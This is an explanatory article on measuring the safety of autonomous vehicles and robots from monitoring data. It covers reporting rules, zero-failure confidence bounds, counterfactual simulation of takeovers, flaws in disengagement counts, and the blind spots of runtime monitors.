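# Measuring the safety of deployed autonomous systems from monitoring data, and the limits of monitoring

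## What monitoring data contain and what a safety figure claims

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, drones that fly their own routes, pavement delivery robots and software agents (programs that work through a task by issuing commands on a computer). All of them produce records while they work. Safety monitoring means collecting those records, along with reports from bystanders and officials, and using them to estimate how often the system causes harm or nearly does. These estimates can affect how a company is allowed to operate. Since April 2026, for example, California can reduce a company's driverless fleet or its hours of operation, and the company can ask the state to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem.

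### Who records what

The machine itself produces most of the data. A driverless car can store readings from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), its speed and position, and the commands its software sent to the brakes and steering. Many systems also carry a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the system, its inputs or its surroundings during operation and can log each check. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a trial of one on public roads. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, sat in the boot of an autonomous car and tested 60 written rules against live sensor data for two hours. It completed 612,000 monitoring cycles, about 85 a second, and detected 23 violations. Each violation meant that the car had approached or crossed a limit an engineer had written down, but the count doesn't show whether anybody was in danger.

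An analyst must be able to reconstruct a decision to judge it afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that a log would ideally hold the software version and configuration, the synchronized inputs, and tags for the driving conditions and operating mode for every decision of a safety check. They concede that this may not always be practical. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large American field trial of vehicles that exchange safety messages, is a precedent. Its researchers recorded video, along with vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, and analysts later noted the road geometry, manoeuvre, lighting and weather from the recordings.

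Other designs record selectively. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an architecture for automated vehicles that starts recording data automatically when a safety measure begins. A log built only in this way would hold plenty of data from around the monitor's alarms but little from other times, so it would be a poor place to look for failures the monitor missed. The architecture also includes a remote control centre that receives camera images and lidar scans and hands the vehicle to a human operator when the technical system cannot resolve a problem. The operators' interventions form a second set of records.

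In the United States, regulators require companies to report part of this private material. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, covers crashes. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, adds miles driven and several kinds of events short of a crash.

| Record | What it covers | When the company must send it |
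|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Death, transport to hospital, air-bag deployment, tow-away, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | Within five days of learning of it |
| Lesser crash | Mainly property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it | Monthly in testing, quarterly in commercial service |
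| System failure | A person taking over because of a malfunction | Monthly in testing, quarterly in commercial service |
| Hard braking | Sharp loss of speed on a faster road | Monthly, in testing only |
| Miles travelled | All permit types | Monthly in testing, quarterly in commercial service |
| Police notice | A traffic violation that an officer alleges | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

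Each row depends on a definition that somebody chose. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) defines hard braking as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. An identical stop on a 25-mile-an-hour street generates no report. The federal order treats a crash as involving the automated system if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This window covers crashes like one in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down.

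The rest of the data come from outside the company. The federal order requires a company to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which can come from media stories, customer complaints or lawsuits, even before the company has verified them. Emergency services also see incidents that never become crashes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the federal agency wrote to developers in July 2026 about driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. By January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority had already compiled 9-1-1 calls about stopped or erratic robotaxis. In a letter described in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the authority said the reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total. Most of the reports came from late at night,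 when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think to call 9-1-1 about a stationary car.

Official files also contain mistakes. NHTSA acknowledges that companies reporting under earlier versions of its order sometimes labelled driver-assistance systems as fully automated, and vice versa. Anyone who computes a rate for driverless cars from those files has to correct the mislabelled reports first.

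### Measuring safety and protecting it

A runtime monitor can provide evidence about how safe a system is, and it can also act to keep the system safe. A monitor that can intervene, for example by braking or switching to a simpler controller, is a *protective monitor*. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about monitors that intervene. It describes safety monitors as components that check whether the system is violating a safety property and trigger a corrective action if it is.

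The standard arrangement has three roles: doer, checker and fallback. The doer is the main controller, which often contains neural networks too complex to verify by traditional means. It proposes the next action, and the checker examines it. If the action passes, a switch sends it to the motors and brakes. If it fails, the switch hands control to the fallback, which brings the machine to a safer state. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues describe the aviation version in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. The standards body ASTM International proposes it for aircraft functions that are hard to certify directly. In this version, the fallback must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence of the rigour behind it. The design is attractive because engineers can concentrate their proof on the recovery function and its trigger, and leave the complicated part of the system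 unproven.

How well this works depends on having a decent fallback, which is hard to build for machines that see with neural networks because even a simple backup controller needs to know where the obstacles are. Ferreira and colleagues observe that designers therefore often settle for handing control to a human or braking hard. A handover can be dangerous when there are only seconds to react, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Ferreira and colleagues also expect a monitor to keep the system available, since one that rejected everything would prevent many accidents but also stop all deliveries.

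A protective monitor also has to act in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that designers should specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and the person or body with authority to resolve the event. One rule from Schirmer and colleagues has much of this form. When an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the drone must trigger a safe landing within 30 seconds. Without the deadline, the rule can become impossible to check, because no finite flight log could refute the claim that the drone will eventually land. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists stale information, wrong thresholds, gaps in coverage and operators overwhelmed by alerts among the causes of monitor failure.

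A monitor can protect a system well without measuring how safe it is. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically output only whether a constraint was violated, with no quantified confidence in the probability of failure. To calculate a rate from these verdicts, an assessor needs the *ground truth*, meaning the correct decision or actual event, established independently of both the system and its monitor. Interventions make this harder. Salako and Muhammad note that if a robot brakes and nobody is hurt, the outcome does not show that braking was necessary, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

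### The parts of a safety claim

Here, a *safety claim* is a statement, made with a specified level of confidence, that the rate of a named harm is below a specified figure under specified conditions. A statement like "The robots are safe" is too vague for records to support or refute. Safety claims are used in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

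The calculations from here on use an invented fleet of delivery robots that has made 10 million street crossings. A crossing begins when a robot leaves one kerb and ends when it reaches the other. The fleet's owner might claim, with 95% confidence, that a robot injures a person in fewer than one crossing per million at signal-controlled junctions in daylight and dry weather.

*Harm.* The choice of harm determines how many events a rate is based on, from hundreds for all crashes to two for deaths in the data cited by the California State Assembly paper. It reports that companies notified the federal agency of 927 crashes in the preceding twelve months. Since 2021, the reports have included 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

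The *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of *exposure*, which is the amount of operation over which the failures were counted, in units such as miles, flights, crossings or decisions. Converting a rate per decision to a rate per mile requires knowing how many decisions the system makes per mile. Salako and Muhammad bound a safety check's chance of error per decision, but they state that their examples do not yet link that figure to risk per hour or per mile. A checker that makes 85 decisions a second and one that makes a single decision per junction could have the same error rate per decision but very different error rates per mile.

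The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a camera drone that may fail and drop from the sky once every thousand hours. The drone is not safe as an aircraft, but the operation may well be safe if the operator flies it only over unpopulated land. Claims can also cover much narrower conditions. One in Salako and Muhammad's paper covers a signal-controlled urban junction, by day, in dry weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on software version 5.2.

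*Confidence.* A failure rate computed from a limited record could be low by luck. The confidence level describes how much the calculation allows for that luck. The simplest example is a record with no failures.

### What a record with no failures supports

Suppose the invented fleet's log contains no injuries at all in its 10 million crossings. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If each crossing carries a small probability *p* of an injury, and the crossings are independent of one another, the probability of getting through *n* of them without one is

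(1 − *p*)^*n*

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 10 million crossings the bound is 3 in 10 million, or 0.3 injuries per million crossings. That would satisfy the owner's figure of one per million, provided all the crossings took place in the conditions the claim covers. If only 200,000 of them were in snow, the bound for snow is 3 in 200,000, or 15 per million, and the other 9.8 million crossings don't lower it unless somebody can argue that snow doesn't affect the risk.

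The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which would require an assumption about the likely rate before seeing the data. For 99% confidence, the assessor replaces the 3 with 4.6.

The same formula shows why testing before deployment cannot establish very low failure rates. California now requires a company to drive an ordinary-sized autonomous car 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can obtain a driverless permit. If each mile counts as a trial and nothing goes wrong, the bound is 3 in 50,000, or about one failure per 17,000 miles. This is some evidence against frequent failures but almost none about rare ones. To support a rate below one per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a failure. All the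 holders of Californian test permits together drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, so at that pace the test would take about 33 years. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier statistical work that reached the same conclusion about road testing alone. Developers can shorten this time by simulating rare and difficult situations, but the result then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real streets. Deployment provides the missing miles, but it also exposes the public to any failures the tests did not find.

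Independence is one of two assumptions in the bound that should be questioned whenever it is used. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the roads as a result. Those stops had a common cause, so they were not independent events, and a long period without incident before such an event provides less information than its mileage suggests. Salako and Muhammad call independence between successive decisions "only approximate, at best".

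The other assumption, easier to forget, is that the monitoring would have recorded every event. A *missed event* is a failure that the monitoring did not record. The *detection probability* is the chance that the monitoring records a given failure. A *blind spot* is a kind of failure that a monitor never or almost never detects. The formula 3/*n* accounts for none of these, so it gives the same bound whether a zero comes from a careful log or a broken sensor. The California State Assembly paper reports that, before the 2026 rules, robotaxi immobilizations had become common and the Department of Motor Vehicles knew of them only through social media and the news. An analyst who relied on mandatory immobilization reports would have counted zero events over millions of miles.

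## Turning operating records into a count of failures

Many events in a safety record are not failures of the system, and some serious failures are never recorded as crashes. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 crashes that Waymo reported in Los Angeles County between January and early October. The robotaxi was stopped in 82 of them. A stopped car can still be at fault, for example if it stopped somewhere dangerous, but the total does not separate those cases from ones where another driver hit it at a red light. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because the robotaxis kept entering active construction zones. Waymo said the recent cases on one freeway involved no injuries or collisions, so a crash count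 would have left them out.

To count failures from operating records, an analyst first specifies which harm or wrong decision to count, chooses a unit of exposure, and fixes the software version and operating conditions. The system then logs each decision, and the analyst judges it by a rule written beforehand. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the results can make the results look better, even without meaning to.

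### Choosing what to count

An analyst can count harms, such as injuries, or wrong decisions, such as letting a robot leave the kerb in front of a moving car. Wrong decisions usually outnumber injuries, so they accumulate faster, but the analyst then needs separate evidence of how often such a decision ends in an injury. An option between the two is to count physical contacts. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes every contact between a Waymo car and another object, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. This definition requires little judgement, but it counts trivial bumps and serious collisions alike, so the paper also grades each event by the injury it was likely to cause.

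The next choice is the unit of exposure. Salako and Muhammad use one call to the monitor, meaning one occasion on which it returns a verdict, rather than one camera or lidar reading. The choice of unit can change the count greatly. Suppose one of the invented delivery robots has a monitor that runs ten times a second, and for ten seconds it wrongly allows the robot to keep moving towards a hazard. Those ten seconds contain 100 failures if the analyst counts decisions, but only one if the analyst counts crossings. At 85 checks a second, the rate in the *SENTIL* trial, the same ten seconds would produce 850 failed decisions.

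Failures can be counted as wrong decisions or as failed crossings, as long as exposure is counted in decisions or crossings to match. Dividing the 100 wrong decisions by the number of crossings would overstate the rate of failed crossings a hundredfold. A less obvious mistake is to treat the 100 decisions as independent evidence. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of failures in the same amount of operation would be about 81 to 122. For a single failure, the interval is about 0.03 to 5.6, which is much wider relative to the count. The ten-second hazard supports only the second interval, because all 100 wrong decisions came from the same continuing mistake.

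An analyst can log every decision and still avoid counting one failure several times by grouping neighbouring errors about the same object into one event. The grouping rule has to state in advance how long a gap separates two events. For stuck vehicles, California's new reporting rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require a company to report whether several of its cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of one another at the same time. This helps an analyst recognize a single breakdown that affected them all.

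Holding the software version constant prevents an analyst from averaging results from before and after a fault was repaired. Schwall and colleagues did this when they re-ran incidents from 2019 in simulation, using the version each car had been running at the time. Engineers had already learned from those incidents when they wrote the newer software, so testing that software on the same incidents could have overstated its safety.

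The analyst also has to track operating conditions, which can change from one moment to the next. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the claim covers speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second, so a car that briefly reaches 15.1 leaves the range and then re-enters it. The decisions it makes while outside that range stay in the log, but the analyst leaves them out of the count.

### Judging each decision

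The rule for judging a monitor's decisions must not depend on the monitor's own score. For example, a monitor might overestimate the distance to a parked van and let the car carry on too long. If the analyst worked out the correct answer from the same estimate, the monitor would appear to be right and the error would not be counted. Under Salako and Muhammad's rule, the correct answer is "intervene" if the action proposed by the car's main software would violate a safety condition fixed in advance, and "allow" otherwise.

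They illustrate the procedure with a synthetic log, from which these six decisions come:

| Decision | Car's speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's output | Correct answer | Basis for correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 7.4 | Allow | Allow | Observed |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 7.6 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed |
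| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | Intervene | Allow | Reconstructed |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | Allow | Allow | Observed |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | Allow | Intervene | Observed |

The monitor correctly let the car continue at decisions 417 and 421, so these are true negatives. It correctly intervened at 418 and 419, so these are true positives. Decision 420 is a false positive, or false alarm, because the monitor intervened when the car could safely have continued. Decision 422 is a false negative, or miss, because the monitor allowed an action that called for intervention. Decision 418 then drops out of the count because the car was going slightly too fast for the chosen conditions.

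The three measurements in each row are only part of what the monitor received, and they are not enough to judge its decisions. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to impact if nothing changes. This time was 3.08 seconds at decision 419 and 3.07 seconds at decision 420, yet intervention was correct at 419 and wrong at 420. Whoever judges these decisions needs the fuller recording, including what the object did next.

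Salako and Muhammad suppose that the complete log holds 50,000 decisions made within the chosen conditions. Judging them yields 2 false alarms, 2 misses and 49,996 correct decisions, so the overall error rate is 8 per 100,000 decisions. Analysts should record the two types of error separately, because an estimate based on four failures of unknown type can be too optimistic.

Two misses in 50,000 decisions is a rate of 4 per 100,000, but this rate does not give the chance that the monitor misses a danger. To calculate that, an analyst has to know how many of the 50,000 decisions called for intervention, and the totals do not include this number. If 20 did, the monitor missed 10% of them, and if 2,000 did, it missed 0.1%. A monitor that runs mostly on empty roads can therefore have a low miss rate per decision and still miss a large share of the dangers.

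The excerpt also shows how closely errors can cluster. If all six rows concern the same object, as the steadily falling distance suggests, the car closed 3.7 metres at about 7.4 metres per second. The excerpt would then last half a second, with the false alarm and the miss a fifth of a second apart. At that rate of decisions, a monitor makes 50,000 in about 83 minutes, and all four errors could come from one confusing encounter.

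A reviewer who spent ten seconds judging each of the 50,000 decisions would need 139 hours. Salako and Muhammad list the cost of human judgment among the reasons that failure records often lack detail. Software can do some of the judging when the recording shows the correct answer. They cite Farid and colleagues, who evaluated a monitor of trajectory predictions by comparing the car's predicted paths for other road users with the paths they actually took. This comparison does not depend on the monitor's output.

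In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, the American field trial, analysts reviewed the recordings themselves and used four categories: valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and valid rejections. These correspond to the four outcomes in the synthetic log. The system gives no alert in the last two cases, so the analysts could find them only because the recording ran continuously.

### Reconstructing what an intervention prevented

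Three of the six decisions in the excerpt are interventions. The recording doesn't show whether they were correct, because the car never followed the path the monitor rejected. An intervention can also spoil the evidence about an earlier decision. Salako and Muhammad allow an analyst to judge a decision from observation only if no later intervention changed the events the rule depends on. In the excerpt, the monitor allowed the car to continue at 417 and intervened about a tenth of a second later. The "observed" label at 417 is therefore sound only if the analyst could apply the rule before the intervention had any effect.

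In a simulator, an analyst can let accidents happen. Salako and Muhammad describe how Terrosi and colleagues recorded runs of a simulated controller and then replayed them with a safety monitor switched on. Comparing each run with its replay clearly shows what the controller does by itself and what the monitor changes, but the results apply to real streets only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. If the simulated drivers are more alert than real ones, the original runs contain too few accidents, and the monitor's interventions look less necessary than they are.

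On public roads, estimating what would have happened without an intervention requires a counterfactual simulation. Schwall and colleagues used one to examine takeovers by the trained operators behind the wheel of Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area. For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the operator acted, along with the recorded sensor data. They then simulated the path the software would have taken and checked whether it overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.

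A simulated overlap does not prove that there would have been a collision. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind appears to drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

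For takeovers with an overlap, Waymo therefore replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person responds to an emergency. The model starts when events depart from what the person expected, adds a response time, and limits how hard the person can brake or swerve. Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. If the two paths still met, Waymo counted the simulation as a contact.

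More than 99.9% of takeovers produced no simulated contact, but including the simulations still changed the safety record considerably. Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and another 27 takeovers ended in contact in the simulation. Schwall and colleagues classified two of the actual contacts by their simulated outcomes, which were worse, giving 18 actual and 29 simulated events. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag went off or would have been expected to, were simulated. An analyst who counted only actual events would have missed most of the serious ones because the operators had prevented them.

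These figures depend on assumptions about how people would have acted in situations that were only simulated. In one of the eight severe events, a car was travelling the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. If they had assumed a more alert driver, the event might not have been counted.

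The order of the two steps also introduces a bias. The model of human reactions runs only when the recorded paths overlap, so it can only remove contacts. Some takeovers with no overlap might still have ended in a collision, for instance if the Waymo car's changed movement had startled a cyclist into swerving. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that errors are possible in both directions, and that a distracted driver could have caused a collision where the simulation found none.

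Their model also assumes that everyone reacts to a given situation in the same way, although people's reactions vary. Suppose a driver has to react within 1.5 seconds to avoid hitting one of the delivery robots, and 70% of drivers would react in time. A model with a fixed reaction time of 1.2 seconds would count no collision, while a model that allowed for variation would count 0.3 of a collision. Over ten similar interventions, the first model would count zero collisions and the second would count three. Schwall and colleagues mention using probabilities as a possible improvement and say they chose the fixed version for simplicity and transparency.

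The assumptions about the car are easier to check. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that compare the car's real braking with its simulated braking. These tests can validate the simulated car, but not the simulated people around it. The models of those people are proprietary, so an outside analyst cannot re-run the 29 simulated events with different reactions. If a company published its counts under several plausible reaction times, outsiders could see how much the result depends on the model.

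### Why takeover counts are a poor measure of safety

It would be much simpler to count the takeovers themselves. California did this for years under the name of disengagements, and the results are easy to turn into a ranking. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), from an American advocacy group, uses the state's latest annual figures to argue that Nuro's technology is unproven:

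| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's figure is three times as good as Waymo's and 94 times as good as Nuro's, but these ratios don't measure relative safety, because a company can change its figure without changing its software. It can send its cars to quieter streets or tell its safety drivers to wait longer before they take over. Waiting longer would improve the company's position in the table but make the testing more dangerous. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, told the state in 2015 that its objective was "not to minimize disengagements" but to gather as much data as possible while operating safely.

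The Sacramento Bee's *California's self-driving cars are rolling*, a 2017 review of the state's files, reports that Mercedes-Benz explained dozens of its disengagements as "driver was uncomfortable". The files also included a takeover that may have caused a crash. A Google car braked as it approached a junction because it had detected another vehicle about to run a red light. The safety driver switched the system off, and the other vehicle hit the car's side at 30 miles per hour. A tally of disengagements gives this event the same weight as a driver's discomfort.

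The definition of a disengagement also varied. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or safe operation required the system to be off. Schwall and colleagues counted any switch out of automated driving. Their 27 simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of disengagements, so there were more than 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Waymo's recent figure for California is one every 19,234 miles. The years, places and software differ, but the broader definition probably accounts for much of the gap.

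Takeover counts may still be useful inside a company that keeps its routes and driver instructions constant. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its engineers presumably know whether the software got worse or the tests got harder, but the public can't tell from these averages.

California has now dropped its requirement for disengagement reports. The California DMV writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and covered even routine and precautionary deactivations. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

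This should remove many of the takeovers that had no bearing on safety, but the company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. A broken lidar clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the company should report a failure when every component works and the software misreads a row of traffic cones. The definition covers situations in which driving performance is "degraded or inhibited", and a strict reading would include the misread cones. On a looser reading, the company would have no system failure to report even if the driver had prevented a serious crash.

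The new reports on hard braking contain more of what an analyst needs to judge the decision to brake. For each event, the company must give the time and place, the type of object the system perceived, the object's distance and the closing speed. The company can list the object as "no recognized object", and those events are an obvious place to start looking for false alarms. Companies must begin filing these reports 120 days after the rules take effect.

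All of this information comes from the system's own perception, however, so it does not establish what was actually on the road. If the software mistakes a plastic bag for a child, the report will list a vulnerable road user. An analyst needs video or another independent record to discover the mistake, but a routine braking report does not have to include one. The department can ask for camera footage when a police officer has alleged a traffic violation. The opposite mistake is harder to find in these reports, because a car that mistakes a child for a plastic bag and drives on has no braking event to report.

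## Finding and estimating the failures that monitoring misses

A monitoring record can miss a failure even when every device works as designed, for example when a car mistakes a child for a plastic bag and drives on. Engineers can find some blind spots by studying how a monitor works. To estimate how many events the monitor has missed, an analyst needs information beyond its alarms, such as a random audit or a second observer.

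### Causes of blind spots

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the system it checks can make the same mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors examine a system's decisions but often assume that its perception software has represented the surroundings correctly. Suppose the invented delivery robots follow a rule against leaving the kerb when a vehicle is less than four seconds away. If mud on the camera hides a van, the controller and the monitor both classify the road as clear, and the log records that the robot obeyed the rule. A second camera would help against mud, but fog would affect both cameras. These shared errors also limit how much risk a protective monitor can remove.

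Some objects never appear in the data a monitor receives. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts collisions from the messages passing between the parts of a car's driving software. The messages contain the positions of detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the messages don't include her distance or speed. A reviewer could still find her in the raw camera images or in a bystander's video, but not in a log that keeps only lists of detected objects.

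Neural networks can also be confidently wrong. A network that classifies images usually gives each possible label a score, and a simple monitor raises an alarm when the top score is low. Ferreira and colleagues explain that softmax, the usual scoring step, only rescales the network's outputs to add up to one. Nobody designed it to produce meaningful probabilities, and it often gives a wrong label a high score. They describe a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot label it correctly, however high its top score.

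More careful ways of estimating uncertainty exist, but Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the provably accurate ones take too much computation for real-time use. The approximations are either still too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. Another type of monitor flags images that differ from the training data. It might catch the dog, but it can also flag harmless images and miss familiar ones that the network misreads.

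Rule-based monitors avoid these problems but cover only the hazards that somebody anticipated and could express as a rule. For a mobile robot in a factory, an engineer can turn "do not collide with a human" into a check that the braking distance is shorter than the distance to any obstacle the laser detects. Ferreira and colleagues show that this is harder for a car, because the laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may need to slow only slightly. A rule about raw camera pixels would not capture the risk of a collision.

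Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, most of them from the car and telecommunications industries, and identified 17 challenges in specifying training data and monitors. Five of the ten had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not trace how a fault inside it would lead to a failure. One said that the team's supplier would not disclose the details.

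The interviewees also described problems that discourage extra checks. Car computers have little spare capacity, and a slow monitor can delay the functions it protects. One engineer said that a second opinion reduced the number of correct detections that got through. Another objected to making the monitor solely responsible for safety, saying that the model and the monitor should provide it together. Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they give practical reasons why a known hazard may go without a check.

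An alarm can be correct and still come too late. One common rule raises an alarm when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is too short. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulations, this rule raised an alarm before every crash at a junction, but typically only 1.1 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary object covers 16.5 metres in that time. If it immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 14 metres. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the object at about 17 miles per hour. An analyst who counts any alarm before the crash as a detection would count both cases as successes for the monitor.

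People may also ignore a timely alarm, especially if most alarms are false. Cheng and colleagues' monitor checks the car 20 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm per second of safe driving on average, and a rate of 1% means 12 a minute. Successive checks tend to agree, so the alarms would come in bursts, but an operator watching several cars might still begin to dismiss them. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces the interruptions, but the monitor then misses more crashes. At the stricter of two settings, this requirement cut the share of simulated highway crashes that the monitor detected from 84% to 64%. If the company counts only the alarms that an operator confirmed, it will also miss any real event whose alarm the operator dismissed.

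### How many faults cross-checks can identify

Engineers can look for perception errors by comparing the outputs of modules that estimate related quantities. A car might estimate its position from satellite signals, from a lidar scan matched to a map, and from the movement between successive camera images. Tall buildings can disturb the satellite signal, and crowds can distort the camera estimate. The car can discard an estimate that disagrees with the others.

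*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) calculates how many faults such comparisons can identify. It adapts a 1960s theory about computer processors that test one another. Module A can test module B without B testing A. A working module always gives the correct verdict, while a faulty one may give either. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module when at most *t* modules are faulty.

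A system of *n* modules has this property if and only if it meets three conditions. First, *n* is at least 2*t* + 1. Second, each module is tested by at least *t* others. Third, for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

Antonante and colleagues use a ring of five processors as an example. Processor 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and so on until 5 tests 1. Five processors would be enough to identify two faults if they performed more tests, but here each has only one tester, so the limit is one fault. Suppose processor 1 fails its test and the others pass. If there is at most one fault, processor 1 must be faulty. If there could be two, processor 2 might be faulty as well, because only processor 1 tests it and a faulty processor's test results are unreliable. The five results can be the same in both cases.

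The limit matters most when faulty modules agree with one another. A car with three position estimates that all test each other can identify one faulty estimate. But if two estimates rely on the same outdated map and give the same wrong position, the correct estimate looks like the faulty one. Adding two more modules that use that map would satisfy the formula for two faults, but an error in the map could then cause four faults at once. The guarantee holds only if no more than *t* modules fail together, and the modules' own results may not show when more than *t* have failed.

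### Searching for a monitor's misses in simulation

Cheng and colleagues tested how well monitors predict collisions of a car driven by Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA driving simulator. In one set of runs, six vehicles surrounded the car on a highway and cut in or braked suddenly. In the other, the car crossed a junction used by five other vehicles. The simulator recorded every collision, so the researchers could label each moment, or frame, as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. Analysts of real traffic usually lack this ground truth.

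The table gives the share of unsafe frames each monitor detected. The researchers had set the alarm thresholds on separate runs, aiming for false alarms in 5% of safe frames.

| Monitor | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about safe distances | 0% | 2.0% |
| Network that flags departures from crash-free driving | 11.1% | 23.4% |
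| Cheng and colleagues' monitor, initial version | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues' monitor, after further training | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The rules about safe distances also show how a loose definition of detection can overstate a monitor's performance. They raised an alarm at some point in 3 of the 25 highway runs that ended in a crash, so counting by run would give them three detections. But all of those alarms came in safe frames, more than three seconds before the collision, and were probably unrelated to it.

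To train the monitor further, Cheng and colleagues searched for situations it handled badly. They ran a simulated scenario, compared the monitor's predictions with the outcome, and created similar scenarios wherever the errors were large or varied sharply. After every 20 runs, they retrained the monitor and recalculated its errors. After six hours of this, they tested it on the unsafe frames that the initial version had missed. It detected 31.2% of them on the highway and 47.9% at the junction, compared with 13.5% and 38.8% after six hours of randomly chosen scenarios.

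More than half of the known misses therefore remained in both settings. Retraining also appears to have created new misses. The highway test had 1,242 unsafe frames, and the initial monitor caught about 607 of them. If the later test covered all 635 frames that the initial monitor missed, the retrained monitor caught about 198 of those. Added to the earlier 607, that would make about 805. The retrained monitor caught only about 700, so it must have missed roughly 105 frames that the initial monitor had caught.

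The search also cannot find a hazard that the scenarios leave out. Cheng and colleagues varied 20 settings on the highway and 10 at the junction, including the positions, speeds and start times of other vehicles, but no combination of those settings would produce a case with a person lying under the car.

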